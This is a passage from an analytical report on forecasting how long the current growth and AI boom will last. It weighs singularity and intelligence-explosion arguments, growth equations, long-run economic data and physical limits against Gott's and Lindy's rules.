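The statistician I. J. Good gave a different reason to expect a break from past trends. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument doesn't depend on past trends. Good also discussed how hard it is to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, but he was writing about machine memory, not his own forecast.

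In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", which limits how far ahead we can forecast. But he relied on a past trend to estimate when it would come. Computer hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and largely on that basis he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

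The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on trends even more. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that our forebears expected the future to be much like their present. He expected the 21st century to see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) dated the singularity to about 2045.

### Three claims that don't fit together

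Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He thought the schools' modest claims supported one another but their strong claims tended to conflict.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, whose strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. This is an objection to extending past trends in a straight line, but it still relies on those trends. Kurzweil in fact relies on the past more than Gott, who needs only the age of a boom. Kurzweil needs the shape of the curve and a reason to think it will continue.

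The strong claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that we can't predict what minds smarter than ours will do, just as nobody can say where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing as well as Deep Blue. If so, past trends would be worthless for predicting what happens after such minds exist. But a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, doubts that the gap between our understanding and theirs would be absolute. Every computer above a certain threshold can simulate every other one, only more slowly, so he thinks we could still follow later history in extreme slow motion.

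The third school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, expects an intelligence explosion. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Engineers thinking at human speed produced the trend in computer hardware. If machines took over the design work, there would be no reason to expect the old rate to continue, so a forecaster would need a model of what drives progress.

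Yudkowsky points out that extending Moore's law to 2099 contradicts both the second school, which says we can't know, and the third, which says progress will go faster. In a comment on Aaronson's post, he said that Kurzweil gives self-improving AI no role except to keep the existing curve going. This description fits Kurzweil's statement in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that technology will continue to accelerate when it takes full control of its own progress.

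An objector can't use past acceleration to predict the break and then say that the past is uninformative. Vinge could consistently hold that we can use the past to estimate roughly when our models will fail, but not what happens afterwards. We could then forecast roughly how long the present boom will last, if it ends when the models fail.

Vinge also wrote that if no singularity is coming, hardware performance should level off early in the 21st century because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". So the kind of progress he knew ends in both of his futures.

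### When growth runs away

The third school's claim is easiest to assess as an equation. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems on some scale, and suppose they do the research that improves them. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^(1+*b*)

Here *k* sets the speed of growth, and *b* determines how the percentage growth rate changes as *A* rises. If *b* is 0, *A* grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If *b* is below 0, the percentage falls as *A* rises. If *b* is above 0, the percentage rises, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth is called hyperbolic when *b* is 1, though writers on the singularity often use the term for every positive *b*.

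Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−*b*) times as long as the one before. In the table, *A* starts out growing at 10% a year.

| *b* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 20 years |
| 0 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | never |
| −0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | never |
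| −1 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | never |

When *b* is positive, the time left before infinity is 1/(*bg*), where *g* is the present growth rate. A small positive *b* therefore puts the singularity far off. If *b* is 0.1 and growth is 10% a year, it is a century away. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the equation has to fail before then. People who expect a singularity claim that the equation will fail only after *A* has grown enormously.

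A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that Kurzweil predicts a singularity from exponential curves, which never reach infinity. Aaronson answered that Kurzweil also expects the exponential explosions to come faster and faster, which would produce a literal singularity. In the equation, the commenter's exponential curves correspond to *b* = 0, and the faster growth Aaronson described corresponds to *b* > 0.

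In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports a model of such growth from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In that model, the first doubling of intelligence takes seven and a half months. By month 17.9 intelligence is 1,000 times its starting level, and it becomes infinite at month 18. The equation above gives almost the same figures when *b* is about 0.8. By comparison, a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold.

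### Are good ideas getting too hard to find?

Whether *b* is positive depends on how much more research better AI systems can do and how much more research the next improvement needs. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. People catch the fish near the surface first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one.

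The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors studied several industries. They found that research productivity for computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years only because companies put far more people and money into research.

Capacity doubled about 21 times in 43 years while the research needed to keep up the pace rose 18-fold, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. For growth to speed up with AI systems doing the research, each doubling of their ability would have to increase useful research by more than 14%.

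More generally, suppose useful research is proportional to *A*^*p*, and the research needed for each further 1% improvement is proportional to *A*^*q*. Then *b* = *p* − *q*. The chip figures imply that *q* is about 0.2. If doubling *A* doubles the amount of useful research, *p* is 1 and *b* is about 0.8. If doubling *A* raises useful research by only 10%, *p* is about 0.14 and *b* is slightly negative.

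Runaway growth is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and his colleagues measured. This makes *p* the more important unknown. The estimate of *q* comes from chips, and *q* could be quite different for AI software. The estimate also covers about 21 doublings, and nobody knows whether the next 21 would be as easy.

### Thorstad's other doubts, and the replies

Several of Thorstad's other arguments are reasons to expect a low *p*. One is that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better AI systems might design a chip overnight, but somebody would still have to mine the materials and build the factory.

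Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, he says, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which many people would find implausible.

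The problem with this argument is that its conclusion depends on the choice of scale. Strength in chess and Go is usually measured by Elo rating, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in the rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to find a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. AI time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, are a candidate, although completing a task twice as long may not require twice the intelligence.

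Thorstad also cites physical limits as a reason for doubt. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes the circuits harder to cool. He also says that claims of such fast growth need unusually strong evidence, because rapid growth often slows down. A famous model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but it is a little over eight billion.

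Thorstad then argues that the leading defenders don't supply that evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat above average in ability and helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing can't show that the pattern will hold over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to do what Turing did.

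Bostrom's case rests partly on Moore's law. According to Riley Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom thought chip capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. If that were true, extra effort from AI systems would make them improve faster and faster. But the effort wasn't constant, as the 18-fold fall in productivity shows.

One commenter on Harris's summary replied that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get harder to find. The models assume that AI can do most economically useful work and that the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. This is a reason to expect *p* in the equation to be high, since extra output pays for extra researchers. A defender of the paper answered that it never treated diminishing returns as decisive and that it was about machine intelligence, not the size of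 the economy.

Other commenters disputed the bottlenecks. If data runs short, for example, developers can look for algorithms that need less of it or use more computing power to generate some. This answer is good where one input can replace another, but weaker for chip factories, which take years to build. For this reason, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the feedback loops in which AI could improve software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, with the shortest delays, and chip production last, with the longest. The factories would then slow a software explosion only if better software eventually required more chips.

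Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has shown that *b* stays positive while AI improves many thousandfold. He doesn't show that it is negative now, or that it would become negative before AI had greatly changed the world. Both sides get their evidence from the past, including the productivity of chip research and the history of Moore's law. If the prospect of a singularity made past trends useless, most of the evidence for a singularity would be useless too.

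One commenter asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, could convince Thorstad. Measurements of *p* and *q* in AI research would be a reasonable answer. If each doubling of ability took less time than the last while the numbers of researchers and chips stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for a positive *b*. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* similarly treats the question as one about the returns when a mind reinvests its abilities in improving itself.

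### What the objection does to Gott's rule

A singularity would invalidate a forecast that the economy will keep growing by 3% a year. But Gott's rule forecasts only how long a boom will last, and if the boom is a period of change at roughly the present pace, a singularity would end it.

For a boom that began in 1700 and is now 326 years old, the rule gives a 20/346 chance of an end within 20 years, or about 6%. That includes every kind of end, so the chance of a singularity is less than 6%. Somebody who thinks there is a 30% chance of a singularity within 20 years disagrees with the rule, but pointing out that a singularity would be unprecedented doesn't settle the disagreement, because the rule already allows for a boom to end in a way nobody has seen before.

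The 6% isn't a very strong presumption either. Raising it to 50% requires evidence about 16 times as likely if the boom will end within 20 years as if it won't, and raising it to 20% requires evidence four times as likely. Both factors are much smaller than the roughly 10,000 that MacAskill needed to make this century a plausible candidate for the most influential ever.

Confident predictions of a singularity don't clear even the lower hurdle on their own. In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century. Writing in 1993, Vinge mentions the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years. If people make these predictions in every decade, we learn little from another one about whether the end is near. We could learn much more from evidence that nobody had in 1965 or 1993,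 such as AI systems doing a measurable share of AI research.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the outside view

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what kind of evidence should count here in a long 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson favoured what psychologists call the outside view, which forecasts a case from the results of similar cases, whereas an inside view works from the details of the case. For example, people planning a project usually estimate its length more accurately by asking how long their last few projects took than by imagining each step of the new one.

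Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might suddenly improve itself and leave everyone else behind, while Hanson expected a more gradual change across the whole economy, with farming and industry as precedents. Hanson was suspicious of theories built specially for AI, and wanted to see an idea work on familiar cases before anyone applied it to an unfamiliar one.

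Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for things like student projects, where the new case resembles the old ones about as much as they resemble one another. He didn't think AI was like that. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution gives a different forecast from comparing it with the evolution of the human brain. Two people who choose different reference classes can't settle their disagreement without discussing how AI works.

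The 6% figure has the same problem, because the rule gives a 74% chance of an end within 20 years if AI is a separate boom that began in 2019. Anyone who defends the 6% as the outside view therefore has to justify starting the boom in 1700, and the justification will probably concern what AI is and how it affects the economy.

Yudkowsky's own alternative doesn't help much with dates. In his comment on Aaronson's post, he said that fundamental breakthroughs are very hard to time and that Moore's law couldn't predict when AI would arrive. Flight and atomic energy, he wrote, looked 50 years away or impossible both when they were 100 years away and when they were five years away. Aaronson doubted this for atomic energy, because physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood what a bomb would take. But he agreed that his own estimate for AI, many centuries or even millennia, was only a guess.

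If Yudkowsky was right about timing, we can learn from a causal model that the old trend will break and still be very unsure when. A forecaster might then reasonably keep the 6% as a starting point, but should replace it once somebody has measured the parts of the mechanism, because those measurements reveal something about the time scale. If the only claim is that AI is different from everything before it, no observation could count against it, and a forecaster can't get a date from it.

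### A clock that runs to infinity

Even if the objector is right that growth is hyperbolic and heading for infinity at some date *c*, Gott's rule still gives a forecast if we measure the boom's age by the growing quantity itself. This calculation is original to this report.

Let the running total be proportional to 1/(*c* − *t*), where *t* is the date, and let *D* be the number of years from now until *c*. In *s* years the total will be *D*/(*D* − *s*) times its present size. Gott's rule gives a probability of one half that the total at least doubles before the boom ends, one third that it at least triples, and so on. So

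*P*(the boom lasts at least *s* more years) = (*D* − *s*)/*D* = 1 − *s*/*D*

The probability that the boom is still going falls in a straight line from 1 today to 0 at date *c*, so the boom is equally likely to end in any year between now and then. The median end date is halfway between today and *c*.

| Years until *c* | Present growth of the total | Median remaining life | Chance of an end within 20 years |
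|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% a year | 12.5 years | 80% |
| 40 | 2.5% a year | 20 years | 50% |
| 100 | 1% a year | 50 years | 20% |
| 400 | 0.25% a year | 200 years | 5% |

The formula assumes that nearly all of the total belongs to the boom. If we count only what the boom has added since it began, *a* years ago, the probability becomes

*P* = *a*/(*a* + *s*) × (1 − *s*/*D*)

The first factor is Gott's ordinary forecast in calendar years, and the second is the straight line. For a boom that began in 1700, with *c* 40 years away, the chance that it ends within 20 years is 53%, compared with 6% under the calendar forecast. For other positive values of *b*, the second factor is (1 − *s*/*D*)^(1/*b*). As *b* approaches 0, *c* moves to infinity and the hazard becomes constant, as it is for an exponentially growing clock.

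Believing in a hyperbolic trend therefore makes the rule's forecast much shorter and more precise. But the rule gives no chance of reaching *c*, because the total would have to become infinite first, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the total grows a thousandfold before the boom ends, whatever curve it follows. Anyone who applies the rule on this clock must be far more sceptical of a singularity than Thorstad is, without any evidence about research to justify it.

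The growth of computer chips suggests that the rule is too sceptical. If someone in 1972 had used the number of transistors in the best circuits as the clock, the rule would have given the growth that followed a chance of about 1 in 33 million. We hear about chips partly because they did so well, but there can't have been 33 million comparable technologies to choose from.

Counting doublings instead gives almost the opposite forecast. Suppose the total has doubled ten times since the boom began. The rule then gives an even chance of at least ten more doublings. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half the time remaining before *c*, so the median forecast has the boom ending after more than 99.9% of that time has passed. If *c* is 40 years away, the median end is about two weeks before *c*. Applying the rule to the total itself puts the median end 20 years before *c*. Both forecasts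 take *c* from a curve fitted to past growth, so someone who thinks past growth is uninformative can't use either.

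## What long-run growth data say about breaks and limits

A curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date is worth using only if past growth followed such a curve. Growth could instead have been steady, or it could have jumped a few times from one steady rate to a much faster one. People who expect a singularity can point to precedents if growth has kept accelerating or has jumped before, but if it has been steady, they have to rely entirely on an argument about how AI works.

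### Infinite population in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because the animals compete for food. The three researchers suggested that people are different. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive and may grow faster. The formula that best fitted their data was

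*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the population and *t* is the year. It typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his own time to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The formula gave absurd results for both early and late dates. It put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The table compares its values for later dates with approximate actual populations.

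| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula worked for longer than people often suppose. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the population began to fall behind the prediction in about 1993.

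But the acceleration had ended long before that. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula required growth of only 1.7% in 1968 but 3% by 1994. Fast growth in the 1960s had put the population ahead of the curve, so the end of the trend did not show in the total for another 25 years.

If someone had applied Gott's rule in November 1960 with population as the clock, the median end date for the trend would have been late 1993, halfway to the date when the trend predicted an infinite population. That median is almost exactly right if the trend ended when the population fell below the curve. If the trend ended when the growth rate peaked, the chance of such an early end was only about one in nine under the rule.

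The trend in world population broke after two thousand years, and growth slowed. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted governments to halve the birth rate, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. According to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026), the United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

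### Roodman's model of world output

Population may be the wrong thing to measure, since output has kept growing while families have become smaller. David Roodman's study for Open Philanthropy used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. It ends at $73.6 trillion.

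Roodman wanted a model that allowed for accidents such as the Black Death, so he adapted mathematics that economists use to price financial options. Output in his model tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but random shocks speed it up or slow it down. Each run produces an alternative history. In one run, output had exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it hadn't by 5000 CE.

When he started the model in 10,000 BCE, the median date for infinite output was 1527. When he started it from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. The chance that output would never explode was about 1 in 10^69. No historical evidence could justify that much confidence, and the figure assumes the equation is right.

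Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to one date and using it to forecast the next. If the equation were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, which would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening for any three given dates if the equation were right. All four results since 1990 were low. Growth in the 19th century was faster than earlier acceleration would suggest, and recent growth has been slower.

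The gap has probably widened since. Roodman's fitted curve, based on the outputs it gives for 2037 and 2046, implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019 and about 8% in 2026, while actual growth has been around 3%.

Roodman still takes the curve seriously because ordinary economic assumptions can produce it. Suppose an economy produces one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold.

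The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. Roodman points out that this assumption builds steady growth into the model. His own version, in which the economy invests in improving its technology, is unstable. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, output exploded and then collapsed.

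He thinks the infinity is a sign that the equation stops being accurate at some point, so he doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast. He can't tell whether the recent slowdown is permanent or a pause of about a century.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) explains the same acceleration with a few jumps in the growth rate. Hanson divides the last two million years into growth modes of hunting, farming and industry. Each has its own steady growth rate, and growth speeds up when a faster mode takes over.

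| Mode | Approximate doubling time | Approximate number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 225,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 or 8 |
| Industry | 15 years | 7 or 8 since 1700 |

The last entry comes from the output figures in Naudé, which imply that the world economy has grown about 200-fold since 1700. At first, the economy took much longer than 15 years to double, because industry replaced farming gradually.

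Hanson uses the number of doublings much as Gott uses age. Hunting and farming each multiplied output by a few hundred before a faster mode replaced them, and industry has now done about the same. Hanson took this as a weak sign that another mode might appear within a century. The switch to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the switch to industry about 60 times faster. If output doubles every 15 years, a similar switch would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

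Gott's rule and Hanson's comparison give very different forecasts from the same count of doublings. After about 7.6 doublings, Gott's rule gives a median of 7.6 more, which would take about 175 years at 3% growth. In Hanson's comparison, if industry lasts for nine doublings, as hunting did, it has little more than 30 years left. Hanson's forecast is shorter because it draws on earlier cases, but there are only two, and he chose their start and end dates by fitting a model to the data.

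### Can the early data tell jumps from acceleration?

Naudé tabulates output estimates back to year 1, and they fit neither account neatly. The table shows these estimates converted into doubling times, along with his average for the industrial period and Roodman's recent figure.

| Period | Doubling time at the average growth rate |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | about 5,000 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | about 480 years |
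| 1500 to 1600 | about 240 years |
| 1600 to 1700 | about 610 years |
| 1750 to 2023 | 38 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | 19 years |

Between the years 1 and 1700, output doubled about every 940 years, close to Hanson's figure for farming. But growth was far from steady within that period. It also slowed in the 17th century, just before the fastest acceleration on record, which fits poorly with a smooth curve.

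These details depend on the accuracy of the estimates. Naudé himself thinks the early figures are too flat because historians had to fill gaps in the records, so he replaced them with a curve based on his theory that the Industrial Revolution required six difficult steps. The original estimates have output growing by 33% in the 16th century and 12% in the 17th, while his reconstruction has it growing by 26% and then 28%. The slowdown disappears only because he assumed a formula in which growth speeds up towards 1700.

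In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that most estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to establish that growth was accelerating continuously. A hyperbolic curve can fit the data well largely because growth was slow before the Industrial Revolution and fast after it, but a single transition would produce the same contrast.

The weakness of the early data is a strong objection to using Roodman's curve as evidence for a date. For most of history, his output figures are little more than population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income, so they inherit every error in the population figures. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates are widely used, admitted that theirs were hypothetical and joked that they had occasionally pulled numbers "out of the sky."

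Even if the early estimates are wrong by a factor of two, growth since 1800 has been far faster than the average over the previous two thousand years. Growth has therefore sped up enormously at least once, which shows that a long period of slow growth doesn't guarantee more slow growth. It is still uncertain whether this speed-up was one of several jumps or the steepest part of a continuous curve.

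### Looking for a singularity in recent data

Someone who doubts the ancient figures can look for signs of a speed-up in modern ones. The economist William Nordhaus did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. In his model, growth keeps accelerating if computers and software can easily replace other inputs, especially human labour. The share of income going to owners of capital should then rise, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

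Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth hadn't accelerated. Nordhaus concluded from his tests as a whole that a singularity was not near. His data are too old to cover most of the current AI boom, so his conclusion needs an update. His method is still useful because it identifies what economists can measure before an explosion. But it might give little warning if AI systems improved enormously inside a few laboratories before they affected national statistics.

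### How long can growth of a few percent continue?

The long-run record doesn't settle when growth will next change speed, but physics can put an upper limit on how long the present rate lasts. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that the world economy grows by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, which would make it about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Nobody could travel beyond our galaxy in that time without going faster than light, and he estimates that the galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

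His arithmetic is right, and changing the assumptions makes little difference. At 3% growth, the economy would reach 10^70 times its present size in about 5,450 years. If it doubled every year, it would reach that size in about 233 years, and if it doubled every month, in less than 20 years.

The number of atoms is not a strict limit on economic value, because people might pay more for a better arrangement of the same atoms. Karnofsky concedes that such an economy is imaginable, but thinks it would require a more radical transformation than any in history. He expects growth to slow down, explode or collapse long before then.

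Energy sets a much tighter limit. Naudé reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, which starts from the fact that nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world now uses about 18 terawatts. If energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, it would reach about 160,000 terawatts in 400 years, more than the 121,500 terawatts of sunlight that Earth absorbs. To radiate the extra heat into space, Earth would have to warm to an average of about 83 °C. The oceans would boil after about 414 years.

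The heat would become a problem for people sooner than that. By the same formula, waste heat alone would warm the planet by 2 °C in about 230 years. Even if Earth could tolerate ten times as much heat, growth at 2.3% a year would reach that limit only about a century later.

Solar panels largely avoid the problem of waste heat, because Earth would absorb much of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land. Naudé cites Murphy's estimate that an all-renewable economy growing by about 1.8% a year would need panels on every square metre of land within 250 to 300 years. People could move energy-intensive industries into space, but growth would still reach a limit later.

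These figures are limits on energy use, not output, which is the main weakness in applying them to a boom. If people keep getting more output from the same energy, output can grow after energy use levels off. But after 400 years of 2% output growth with constant energy use, each unit of energy would have to produce about 2,750 times as much as at the start. That might be possible for software or medicine, but it is hard to imagine for food or steel.

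### Faster growth after superintelligence

Faster growth would reach the same limit sooner. Naudé supposes that an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, raises economic growth to 35% a year. He assumes a correlation of 0.9 between growth in output and growth in energy use, and multiplies 35% by 0.9 to get energy growth of 31.5% a year. At that rate, the oceans would boil after about 30 years.

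His paper also gives 26 years, because he mistakenly writes the product of 0.35 and 0.9 as 0.35 rather than 0.315. Even with that mistake, the answer should be nearly 27. Both versions treat the rates as continuous. If energy use instead grew by 31.5% from one year to the next, boiling would take about 34 years.

Treating the 0.9 correlation between output and energy use as a ratio of their growth rates is a more serious mistake. The correlation means that the two tend to rise and fall together. Energy use could grow half as fast as output and still be perfectly correlated with it. If it did, Naudé's continuous formula would give about 54 years.

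He anticipates the reply that AI will become more efficient. Computers still use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the physical minimum needed to erase a bit of information. But if the number of operations keeps doubling, energy use must eventually rise even if computers reach that limit.

An explosion that ended this way would be very brief, but on Naudé's assumptions output would reach about 35,000 times its present level by the time the oceans boiled. The world's power supply would also have to grow about 12,000-fold in three decades, so shortages of power stations or materials would probably slow growth well before the heat did.

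### Cutting off the long tail

Physical limits matter most for the upper end of Gott's interval. For a boom that began in 1700, the upper end is 12,714 more years. If the boom means economic growth of 2% a year, output would grow by a factor of about 10^109 in that time.

Without any limit, Gott's rule gives such a boom a 3.8% chance of lasting beyond Karnofsky's limit of another 8,200 years and a 45% chance of lasting beyond Murphy's limit of another 400. Each limit removes that share of the distribution. The next table uses Gott's scale-free prior for booms in progress, cut off at each limit.

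| Latest possible end | Median remaining life | 95% interval | Chance of at least another 326 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 326 years | 8.4 to 12,714 years | 50% |
| 8,200 years from now | 302 years | 8 to 4,900 years | 48% |
| 400 years from now | 124 years | 4.6 to 378 years | 9% |
| 30 years from now | 14 years | 8 months to 29 years | 0% |

The last row would apply only if superintelligence arrived today and energy use followed Naudé's assumptions. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence might arrive later, or never, has to average over those possibilities.

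With a limit, the average remaining life also becomes finite, at about 780 years for the limit of 8,200 years and 148 years for the limit of 400 years. The lower end of the interval changes much less, because we can learn little from physics about whether a war or a financial crisis will end the boom next year.

Some forecasters expect a limit much sooner than Murphy does. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer model of population, industry and resources, concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years. In its standard scenario, industrial output and food production peak between 2000 and 2025. Naudé cites later studies that found the world still following that scenario fairly closely. But a match during the rise is weak evidence for the predicted fall, because growth that continued past the predicted peak would have looked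 much the same up to that point.

### Mokyr's case for continued progress

Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, argues that there is no technological reason for the growth of economic welfare to slow. He says three things held growth back before the Industrial Revolution: population growth absorbed most gains in income, rulers and invaders plundered successful regions, and inventors rarely knew why their techniques worked, which made the techniques hard to improve.

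Since then, science and technology have helped each other. The Wright brothers flew before anyone had a good theory of flight, and their success encouraged physicists to develop one. Engineers then used the theory to design better wings. Mokyr expects computers, lasers and better microscopes to have similar effects across many sciences. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell 76,000-fold, from $95 million in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015. If it had halved every two years, the pace of Moore's law, it would have fallen only 128-fold.

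He also thinks modern growth is hard to reverse. The wars and political disasters after 1914 did terrible damage but didn't slow world growth for long, because people rarely lose knowledge that is widely shared in print. If he is right, the hazard of a permanent collapse in technology may be lower now than in earlier periods of prosperity, such as the Roman Empire. He worries more about bad government than about a shortage of ideas, though he expects talented people to leave badly governed countries and continue their work elsewhere.

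Mokyr calls it "palpable nonsense" that income per person must stop growing because the planet is finite. Growth can save resources as well as consume them, and cleaner technology counts as growth too. This is a good reply to anyone who treats output and energy use as the same thing, but it doesn't refute Murphy, whose calculation shows only that energy use on Earth can't keep growing at its historical rate.

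Mokyr is less certain about the very long run. He says it will probably remain unresolved whether better tools will always make up for ideas becoming harder to find, but he finds the evidence for a slowdown unpersuasive so far. The fall in the productivity of chip research is some evidence for a slowdown.

He studies how earlier growth started and stopped, and concludes that "the past is a poor guide to the future". His conclusion resembles the singularity objection, but it doesn't rely on superintelligence, which he sets aside as speculative. A forecaster can reasonably cut off Gott's interval at about 400 years for a boom in energy use on Earth, but nobody has found a comparable limit for a boom in useful knowledge.

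## Forecasts of how long the current AI boom will last

A limit on energy use 400 years from now doesn't help predict whether AI will still be improving this fast in 2028. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander made a much shorter-range forecast based on little more than the boom's age. He was answering people who dismiss charts of AI progress because every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens.

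Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a curve will flatten is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist, for example, can predict the course of an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it. AI forecasters understand some of what drives AI progress, such as the cost of data centres. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and nobody really knows why larger models keep getting better. Alexander offers Lindy's law as the default for anyone who doesn't trust the forecasters' models.

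Most people, he says, date the current era of scaling from 2019, somewhat arbitrarily. It was therefore seven years old, and he expected it to continue for another seven "on average", with a 22% chance of lasting less than two. The 22% is Gott's rule:

1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 1 − 7/9 = 22%

Alexander concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level. They should either produce a model of AI progress or explain why they don't start from Lindy's law. This is a fair demand, but Lindy's law also gives an even chance that the trend will end by 2033, so people who expect it to continue for decades should justify their forecast too.

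He made a companion estimate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, for readers who think AI can't match people without a fundamentally new idea. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote. Lindy's law therefore gives a median of nine more years until an advance of the same size, with a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five. He argues that even these sceptics should take the next few years seriously.

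Alexander treats these figures as upper bounds because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly. But he also says that AI companies have little reason to pursue a successor while language models keep improving. If so, the nine years without one were not spent in a failed search, and calendar time is a poor basis for this forecast.

### Is seven the right number?

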